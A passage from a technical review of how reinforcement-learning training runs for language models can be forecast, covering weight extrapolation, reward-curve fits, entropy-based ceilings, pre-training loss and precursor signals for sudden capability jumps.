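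Removing the noise from RLVR would have taken too much computation, so the team added noise to supervised fine-tuning instead. Randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens raised the median R² of the weights from 0.426 to 0.582, and reversing it for parts of whole sequences raised it to 0.568. Beyond a certain level, more noise lowered R² again. Adding some noise therefore straightened the path, but these values are well below the lowest RLVR median of 0.732, so noise may not fully explain why RLVR's path is so straight. The supervised run also used different training data and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RLVR runs, so comparing them directly is unreliable.

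The team also derived an approximation for the average GRPO update:

average update ≈ √(p / (1 − p)) × v

Here p is the model's success rate and v is a fixed direction, the average push from successful answers at the start of training. The derivation assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. For success rates between 20% and 80%, the factor multiplying v stays between 0.5 and 2, so the weights move in nearly the same direction at a fairly steady pace.

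### Building a later model from early checkpoints

If each weight moves along a line, two checkpoints are enough to estimate a third. From the weights at steps 0 and t, the prediction for a later step T is

W_T = W_0 + (T/t) × (W_t − W_0)

Wang and colleagues tried this on checkpoints from DeepScaleR, a public project that trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. When they extrapolated the weights from steps 0 and 300, the predicted checkpoints improved in accuracy on AIME 2024 up to about step 900 and then declined. Small errors in the estimated slope cause larger errors in the predicted weights as the extrapolation gets longer.

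Returning to real training at intervals limits these errors. In one schedule, the team alternated 20 real updates with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real updates, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach. Nine such cycles total 1,080 steps, about the same number, but only a sixth of them were real updates.

The team also extrapolated the model's logits, the scores it computes for possible next tokens, without changing the weights. Average accuracy on four tests was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. The programming result is hard to interpret because the ordinarily trained model scored 17.9% there but 27–29% in another of the paper's comparisons. A model that outperforms the real run may be useful, but it does not accurately predict that run.

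*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RELEX, a more selective method based on the observation that a model's weights move mostly in one direction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported, across eight models and seven algorithms, that a single direction of change recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and that the weights move along it linearly.

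RELEX works on each block of weights separately. It collects the changes since step 0 at every observed step and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction v₁ that captures most of the movement. It then fits a line to the distance travelled along v₁ and extends it:

W_T = W_0 + (aT + b) × v₁

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Movement in every other direction counts as noise, and RELEX discards it. Wei and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps and compared the results with RELEX's predictions.

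| Model | MATH accuracy before training | After 500 real steps | RELEX | Real steps RELEX used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 100 |

RELEX closely matched the real runs, including on other tests. Averaged over MATH and five competition tests, it scored 1.6 and 0.7 points higher than the real runs for the two smaller models and 0.9 points lower for the largest.

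However, much of the improvement came very early. With a 75-step window, the models that RELEX predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%, 79.6% and 83.7% on MATH. They had made 84%, 73% and 67% of the full gains, so RELEX had to forecast only the last four to six points. For Qwen2.5-Math, part of the early gain probably came from quick changes in format or habit, which training on a single problem can also produce.

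The models RELEX predicted matched the trained ones much more closely in score than in weights. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted change in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's weights with the real change, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, by which time the predicted change was also 2.7 times too large. Multiplying 0.35 by 2.7 gives about 0.95, which suggests that RELEX moved the weights roughly the right distance in the real direction, and much further in directions that had little effect on accuracy.

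The prediction eventually breaks down, and how soon depends on the observation window. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a 50-step window gave 84.7% at step 500 but only 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the untrained model. A 125-step window still gave 85.6% at step 1,000. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the short window did better, with 78.3% compared to 50.9% for the long one. Wei and colleagues conclude that engineers have to choose the window by testing it on each model family. That is a problem for forecasting, because they must choose the window before the real result is available.

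The straight line is also disputed. Wei and colleagues mention a competing method, NExt, whose developers argue that movement in the main direction need not be linear and train a predictor to follow the curve. In their own tests, a cubic curve reached only 0.1% accuracy at step 500, but a small neural network reached 72.1%, slightly better than the line.

### How a steady rise can look sudden

Among the tokens that Wang and colleagues tracked, the log-probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily during training, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. The log-probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed. Those that changed most also tended to change most linearly. A steady rise in log-probability can look sudden in word counts, because the counts depend on the probability itself and not on its logarithm.

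Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log-probability of "wait" is the same at every position in an answer and rises linearly from −9 to −3 over 2,000 steps.

| Step | Log-probability | Expected uses per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 1 |
| 500 | −7.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −6 | 25 |
| 1,500 | −4.5 | 111 |
| 2,000 | −3 | 500 |

The log-probability rises by the same amount in each half of the run, but about 95% of the growth in the count comes in the second half. At step 1,000, extrapolating the log-probability linearly would correctly predict 500 uses per 10,000 tokens at the end of the run. Extrapolating linearly from the two counts, 1 and 25, would predict about 50.

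R1-Zero's spike in "wait" may have developed this way, but DeepSeek published no log-probabilities that could confirm it. Unlike a word count, the measurements by Wang and colleagues cover only the places where the untrained model had written "wait", so they can't show whether the trained model starts using the word in new places.

In many runs, plotting the word count on a logarithmic axis would give the same warning. Even at the starting rate in the illustration, 512 answers of 1,000 tokens contain about 60 uses of "wait", enough to reveal a trend over a few steps. Log-probabilities are more useful for behaviour too rare to appear in samples, which can include a correct solution to a hard problem. The solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if each token's log-probability rises at a steady rate, the chance of writing that solution grows by a constant factor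 per step.

### Why a habit becomes more common

Models come to write "wait" more often during training, although no one rewards them for it. To help explain such changes, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several training pipelines and models. Apollo Research wants to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. Measurements would also let researchers test arguments about trait changes, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

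In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a description of such changes that turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. For a habit that is visible in the text, a simple version follows from basic probability. Let z be 1 for an answer that contains the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. Then

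change in the habit's frequency = Cov(w, z)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the habit gain probability faster than the others. Soubki and colleagues call it hitchhiking when a habit spreads because it accompanies whatever the reward favours.

This version also shows how a constant pressure could produce the steady lines that Wang and colleagues observed. Suppose the pressure raises the odds that an answer shows the habit by 1% per update. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line. A habit that starts in one answer in 10,000 takes about 460 updates to reach 1% of answers and another 460 to reach half.

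If no answer contains the habit, z is always 0 and the covariance is zero, so selection cannot make the habit more common. In practice, a language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, and an update based on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. A habit can therefore become more likely before it appears in any sampled answer, and an estimate based only on sampled answers would miss this early increase.

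Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how often traits appeared in models trained with GRPO. Forecasting a later checkpoint also requires the pressure on those traits to stay stable until that checkpoint. The pressure may change around a jump, because GRPO exerts almost no pressure on habits linked to success while nearly every answer fails.

### Would a straight line reveal a jump?

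An R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the typical distance from the line is about 19% of the line's total rise. If the log-probability of "wait" rises by 6, as in the illustration, the typical error is about 1.1, enough to make a predicted word count wrong by a factor of three.

A quantity can also pass the 0.7 threshold by jumping once instead of changing steadily. If a weight stays at 0 for the first half of a run and at 1 for the second half, a straight line through its path has an R² of 0.75. The fits by Wei and colleagues are stronger evidence of steady movement, because R² exceeded 0.98 for most blocks of weights. But they found the directions of movement using all 500 steps, and an observer at step 75 would have had only the less accurate directions available by then.

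From the start of training, the models in these studies also succeeded often enough to learn. Wei and colleagues' three models solved between 48% and 74% of MATH problems before training. Nine of Wang and colleagues' 12 RLVR runs started from models already fine-tuned to reason at length. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GRPO, mathematics and Qwen models, so the evidence for RELEX is narrow even for runs without a plateau.

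Wang and colleagues' formula gives a reason to expect linear extrapolation to work poorly from a plateau. At a success rate of 50%, the factor √(p/(1−p)) is 1. At 0.01%, it is 0.01, so the average push towards successful answers is 100 times weaker. AdamW rescales the updates, so the weights wouldn't necessarily move 100 times more slowly, but much more of their movement would be noise. A line fitted to the early part of a plateau could easily point in the wrong direction. Even if the direction were right, the line would underestimate how fast the weights move once successes become common.

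Neither team reports trying extrapolation during a long plateau. The DELTA puzzles would be a good test because the model solved almost none of them for 450 steps before mastering them. Engineers could save checkpoints from the first 200 steps after the warm-up, use them to construct a predicted model for step 500, and check whether it solves any puzzles. They would need to choose the window and target step in advance. They would also need to repeat the procedure on runs that never improve, to check whether the predicted model succeeds even when the real one doesn't. Fitting the line to checkpoints from the warm-up would be a poor choice because the reward changes when the warm-up ends.

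## The ScaleRL runs: extrapolating the reward curve

An engineer can also forecast a run without using the model's weights, by fitting a curve to the rewards recorded so far and extending it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested this at Meta in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They mainly wanted to compare training recipes without running each one to the end. They combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's, though on newer chips.

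### An S-shaped curve for the pass rate

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, after fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. The team kept 1,000 problems from the same collection out of training. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of them 16 times. The pass rate R is the share of those 16,000 answers that were correct, and the team fitted it with

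R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness, and a larger B concentrates the gain in a narrower range of compute around the midpoint.

For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (C_mid/C)^B is 0.218^1.70, or 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The last column of the table uses an illustrative starting pass rate of 35%.

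| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 41.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 49.8% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 58.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.4% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.8% |

At this steepness, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 13 times as much compute. A jump like the one on the DELTA puzzles would need a far larger B. If a model went from 10% of its gain at step 450 to 90% at step 550, B would be about 22.

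### Predicting the second half of the longest run

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to only the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results lay close to the curve.

However, the forecast covered the flattest part of the run. Between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve rises by only 5% of the total gain, or 1.4 percentage points in the table. Even if the model had started from zero, the rise would have been about three points. A forecast of no further change would have been almost as accurate. The test does show that the run neither collapsed nor started improving rapidly again, which was not guaranteed in a run that long.

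A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, provided a slightly harder test. The team fitted its curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. According to the fit, the model had made 90% of its total gain by the first point and 98% by the second.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. A power law fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 74%, while the S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times. But the team compared the two shapes knowing that the run had levelled off near 65%. An engineer working on a new kind of task would have to choose the shape before seeing where the run levels off.

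### What the fits leave out

The fits normally leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours. In most of the runs this is roughly the first 1,000 steps, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line. For stable recipes the cut-off hardly matters. Including the early results from the longest run gave the same ceiling and steepness. In that run the cut-off removed only about 100 steps, because each step used far more compute. Less stable recipes often levelled off too soon or strayed from the curve early on.

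This omission is awkward for studying jumps. The standard ScaleRL batch has 768 answers, the same as in the DELTA runs. DELTA's 450-step plateau and the rise after it would fit well within the first 1,000 steps. Qwen's rise on Countdown came at about step 30.

The held-out problems also resemble the training problems, so the curve predicts how well a model will do on similar problems. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw results on other tests stagnate early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving, so a correct forecast of the curve would have been misleading about those tests.

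### Changed settings and unstable runs

The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the model. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. This increase is far larger than chance would explain, since the ceilings of three repeated ScaleRL runs varied by at most 1.5 points.

Increasing the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. It also delayed the midpoint from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272, so the longer limit looked worse at first, and a team that compared the two settings early by pass rate alone would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. If engineers change such a setting partway through a run, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, the curve fitted before the change no longer applies.

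The formula only produces rising curves, so it cannot describe a collapse. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and their own starting recipe after about 3,500. Both failures were linked to answers that ran past the length limit. With batches of 768 answers, training typically broke down once 10–15% of answers were too long, and it didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

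The team calls a high share of cut-off answers a reliable warning of instability. This share is easy to log, and the team gives a rough threshold for it, which makes it more practical than most other signals. But the team reports no lead times or false-alarm rates. Runs with another algorithm, GSPO, sometimes lost performance suddenly in the middle of training, and the team found no bug that would explain it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the smaller model but not for Scout.

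### Estimating the ceiling from entropy

Cui and colleagues estimated a run's ceiling from its entropy instead of its compute. The curve they fitted is

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on held-out tests, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants to fit. As entropy falls to zero, exp(H) falls to 1, so accuracy approaches b − a. Suppose accuracy is 30% when entropy is 0.6 and 36% when it is 0.3. Then a is about 0.127 and b about 0.531, which puts the ceiling at 40.4%.

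They fitted the curve to the first 36 steps, about 15% of a run. The forecasts of final accuracy were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. That cutoff is earlier in the run than in the ScaleRL tests, but most of the improvement had probably already happened by then, because accuracy in these runs rose mainly at the start.

The constants hardly changed when the team switched between three training algorithms. They also varied smoothly with model size, so the team suggests using small models to predict the ceilings of larger ones in the same family.

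However, this ceiling applies only if entropy is allowed to fall. The same team designed a penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, the penalty raised Qwen2.5-32B's average over seven mathematics tests from 45.8% to 52.2%. A forecast based on the ordinary run would have put the limit close to the lower figure.

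Khatri and colleagues found a more direct counterexample in the ScaleRL runs when they compared batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was almost the same at each step in both runs, but the run with larger batches did much better on other tests throughout. If entropy determined accuracy for a given model and training set, the two runs should have performed alike.

The formula also implies that lower entropy always means higher accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that accuracy in mathematics was best when entropy stayed in a stable range and suffered when entropy collapsed or grew very large. In some runs Verma describes, however, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. He recommends reading entropy together with held-out accuracy, so entropy has limited value as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

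### Different curves and different benchmarks

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on a wider range of tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and trained another copy of the Qwen model with 5,000 programming problems added. They then fitted two kinds of curve, one S-shaped and one linear in the logarithm of compute, and checked them against results from later in training. The reliability of the predictions depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject of the test.

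Their theory supports both shapes, but only as approximations over a limited stretch of training. The values from the longest ScaleRL run give an S-shaped curve, which we can compare with the straight line that touches it at its midpoint. Between half and twice the midpoint compute, the two differ by at most about 3% of the total gain, so noisy measurements could easily fit both. At ten times the midpoint compute, the S-shaped curve has reached 98% of the total gain, while the straight line has reached 148%. A good fit in the middle of a run therefore does little to show which forecast to trust.

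Mathematics scores improved in every run, but the Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same problems changed in opposite directions on many other tests. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that both base models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell, but its pass@1024 rose. An average over many tests can hide such changes because gains on some tests offset losses on others.

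To find out why, Cheng and colleagues took 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both Qwen3-14B-Base and its mathematics-trained version, and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used a single strategy based on binary search. The team argues that training makes some strategies more common across many tasks, which helps where those strategies work but hurts where the task needs a different one. A model's average score can stay almost the same even when its approach to a question changes almost completely.

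### What pre-training loss predicts

All of these forecasts need data from the start of a reinforcement learning run. Pre-training loss is available before the run begins. It measures how poorly the base model predicts unseen text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues tested it with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves. They then used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move in the solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, pre-training loss predicted pass@1 well for a given amount of reinforcement learning compute.

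Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed number of percentage points, and that number grew with the logarithm of the pre-training tokens. The team saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Loss was less useful for predicting pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, because that share changed little during reinforcement learning in the larger chess models and sometimes fell slightly.

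Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs ended before levelling off, and they argue that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling of an S-shaped curve from such a run. The algebra supports them. While C is much smaller than C_mid, the ScaleRL formula reduces to

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

With B at 1.70, a curve with twice the total gain and a midpoint 1.5 times as late looks the same at this stage. The problem is worse on a plateau like DELTA's, because the measured gain is close to zero and B is also unknown. The data would fit an imminent jump, a much later one, or none at all.

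OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, during which they learn to solve science problems and write code.

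OpenAI's models illustrate his point. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with about 0.90 for o3, but scored only 137, according to figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article.

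In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

These findings are compatible with the chess results. Shen and colleagues varied the base model and kept the later training recipe fixed, whereas GPT-4o and o3 had similar loss but very different later training. Loss can therefore help a developer choose between base models for a known recipe, but it can't predict what a new recipe will add. It also can't indicate that a jump is approaching, because it is fixed before the run begins.

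### How a smooth average can hide jumps

The average pass rate over 1,000 problems can rise smoothly even if the model goes from never solving each problem to always solving it in a single jump. If the jumps happen at different times, the average is the share of problems that have already jumped. If they are suitably spread over the run, the average follows the ScaleRL formula. (With R₀ = 0 and A = 1, the formula is the cumulative distribution function of the log-logistic distribution.) Gradual improvement on every problem could produce the same curve, so the average alone can't show whether individual problems jumped or improved gradually.

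A jump in one skill can also be too small to notice in the average pass rate. If ten of the 1,000 held-out problems depend on a particular skill and the model suddenly masters it, the average rises by one point, which is less than the variation in ceilings between repeated ScaleRL runs. A jump can also be hidden if the model stops solving other problems. In the worked example, the pass rate rose by 1.4 points in the second half of the longest run. That is equivalent to 14 more solved problems, but the model could have started solving 64 problems and stopped solving 50 others.

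The average jumps when many problems depend on the same skill, as the DELTA puzzles do. ScaleRL's training set instead has about 53,000 mathematics problems that require many different methods. Its reward curve is probably smooth partly because of that variety, so it isn't good evidence that the model improved smoothly at each method.

Even two broad subjects can have different reward curves within one run. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together and fitted a separate curve to each. The steepness B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming, a difference that a single curve for both would have hidden.

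Separate curves for narrower groups of problems would reveal more than the average does. ScaleRL's tests already produce the necessary data, since the model answers every held-out problem 16 times. A group of 50 problems would have 800 answers, enough to keep sampling error below two percentage points. But someone has to group the problems by skill before the jump, and a skill nobody thought of would stay hidden in the average. The separate curves would also be harder to forecast. Duan found that a single run's gains on individual problems are much less consistent than gains averaged over many runs.

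The interval between tests also limits how much detail a curve can show. Testing DELTA's BouncingSim run every 100 steps, as in the ScaleRL runs, would have produced a low score at step 100 and a high one at step 200, with no measurement in between.

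## Scored forecasts: small models with known internal precursors

Howe trained small transformers by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. The experiments are useful because Howe repeated the same run with many random seeds, built runs in which the jump could not happen, and fixed the forecasting rule before the test runs began. Nobody has published such a test for DeepSeek-R1-Zero or the DELTA puzzles.

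### Induction and its precursor

The ability is induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Marta Okafor" appeared a page ago and "Marta" comes up again, a model with induction predicts "Okafor", even if it never saw the name in training.

Two attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, do this in sequence. The first copies information from the previous token, so the position of "Okafor" also holds the information that "Marta" came before it. When "Marta" appears again, a head in a later layer uses that information to locate "Okafor" and copy it. The second head can't do this until the first one works, so the previous-token head is a precursor. A transformer with only one layer can't perform induction this way.

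### Thirty runs with identical settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which some passages repeated. The event occurred when a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. A 2-nat advantage typically makes the correct token about 7.4 times as likely. All 30 models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

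The alarm was triggered when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the jumps, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The rule based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the head, and its latest alarm came 25 steps after the jump. Howe had chosen the loss threshold with hindsight so that the loss rule would perform as well as possible.

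The models also became slightly better at copying before the jump. The timing of this early improvement had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump, so it did not help forecast when induction would appear.

The lead of 975 steps is not impressive by itself, because all the jumps fell within 1,750 steps of each other. A fixed alarm at step 5,600 in every run would have come 50 to 1,800 steps early. The precursor did better than this fixed alarm because it narrowed the expected time of each jump to a window of 300 steps and raised no alarm in 15 runs where induction could not develop. Ten of these runs used the same language without repeated passages, and the other five used a one-layer model.

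### Blind tests on new settings

Howe then froze the rule that the jump comes 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, recorded it publicly, and scored it once on each of two new sets of runs. The first row of the table shows an earlier test that used the original settings and was not blind.

| Test | Jumps inside the forecast window | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, 15 seeds kept out of the calibration | 15 of 15 | None in 15 |
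| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | None in 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | None in 3 |

The fixed window worked because these changes hardly affected the pace of training. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and jump became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. The alarm's timing was more stable as a proportion of the time from the start of training to the jump, with a median of 84.3% across 80 runs. A new rule therefore places the jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. It was correct in all five runs of another blind test, which used a learning rate that had not been tried before.

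The proportional rule is more general than the fixed rule but much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the fixed rule gives a window of 300 steps, while the proportional rule gives a window of 1,250 steps, from step 5,550 to step 6,800. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the constant proportion, so it may not hold for other abilities.

### A language that caused false alarms

In the original language, a previous-token head helped only with repeated passages, because elsewhere the current token was enough to predict the next one. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token also improved predictions outside repeated passages. In this language, the head formed whether or not the model could learn induction. The original rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

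Howe had expected this and had already specified a stricter rule, which required the head and the early improvement in copying to appear in the same test. The rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten successful runs it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement in copying could not be used to predict when the jump would happen in the original experiment, and on its own it raised brief false alarms in two runs of this experiment. But it helped rule out runs in which the head had formed for another reason.

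The appropriate version of the rule raised no false alarms across 33 blocked runs. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### Failed forecasts of grokking

Howe had first tried to forecast grokking, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, or 60% of the delay before the network generalised. But this held only while the training method stayed the same.

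The overall size of the weights was a good predictor in ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer determined when the network generalised, this predictor's median lead fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because the change disrupted the signals that had kept its false alarms down. RLVR engineers make comparable changes when they switch rewards or raise a length limit partway through a run. Thresholds fitted to one of the two tasks also didn't work on the other.

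In modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before their jumps. Another signal, which needed no labelled answers, at first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly detected which runs used the altered training method.

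### Research on hidden progress

Internal forecasts depend on the idea that a network can make progress that its loss and accuracy don't show. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with sparse parity, in which a network sees n bits and must learn whether the number of ones in k particular positions is odd. Knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help, because the last can always reverse the answer, so accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. The paper showed that training gradually gives the right positions more weight while the loss stays flat, rather than finding them by luck. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar process in a small transformer that learned modular addition by treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotation. Measures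 based on this method divide the run into three phases, in which the network memorises the training examples, gradually builds the circuit for rotation, and then removes the memorised answers. Such measures require a detailed understanding of the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't, but they are harder to interpret, and the failure of Howe's label-free signal is a reason to test them on blocked runs.

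### Precursors in larger language models

Howe also examined Pythia, a series of language models with public checkpoints. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training, the previous-token head had formed but induction was almost absent. Induction had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens. This happened at the same point in all five Pythia runs that Howe checked, so these runs can't be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

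*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) used Pythia models to forecast when induction would appear. In five models, induction appeared at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. The same ratio predicted the timing in six other models with a median error of 5%, compared with 42.5% when Dong used randomly chosen heads. This was a mild test, because five of the six models differed from standard Pythia models mainly in having duplicate text removed from their training data. OLMo-1B is better evidence because it comes from a different model family and its ratio was almost identical.

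Other abilities appear at less regular times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. The training step at which a model learned to continue a repeated sequence varied widely between seeds, and some small models never learned to.

They then took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Changing up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the ability. This is strong evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment can't show whether the patterns formed before the ability or together with it.

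*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a case closer to a plateau in RLVR. While a model's factual knowledge was hardly improving, the model formed attention circuits for recalling facts, and its knowledge then improved rapidly. That model was also trained by prediction rather than reinforcement learning.

### Attention heads that form during post-training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for similar changes in models trained to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and, every 100 steps, traced which attention heads contributed most to its answers to competition problems. They did the same for a copy fine-tuned on worked solutions.

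In the fine-tuned copy, new heads accumulated. About half were active by step 100, and most stayed active until the end. Under GRPO, only a few new heads were active at a time, and many later dropped out. Their number rose and fell at the same time as the accuracy reward, so it did not predict changes in performance. The tracing method also keeps only the highest-ranked connections, so a very small change could move a head near the cut-off into or out of the count.

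New heads were also an unreliable sign of better reasoning. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged by step 100 of a GRPO run on grade-school problems and halved their activity in the original model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, a loss of three problems out of 30, while its score on MATH rose from 56% to 63%. The heads evidently affected the answers, but whether they helped depended on the test. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, so the usual number of new heads also differs between models.

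### Other internal measurements during reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct across 13 checkpoints from a 600-step GRPO run. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activity into many components, each with a fairly specific role. The features changed smoothly, and about 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 training steps. Most of the strengthening was in features for formatting, such as breaks between steps.

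When Du and colleagues strengthened these features in the untrained model, its accuracy under strict format rules rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. These features therefore explain most of the early rise in reward. But nobody could have used them to predict the rise, because the first checkpoint after the start was at step 50, when most of the change was over. The autoencoder was also trained on all the checkpoints, including the last, so it could not have been used during the run.

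In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B from step 200 to step 2,600 as its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into the model's solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifier's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. Accuracy didn't jump in this run, so the run can't show whether the classifier's score would change before a jump.

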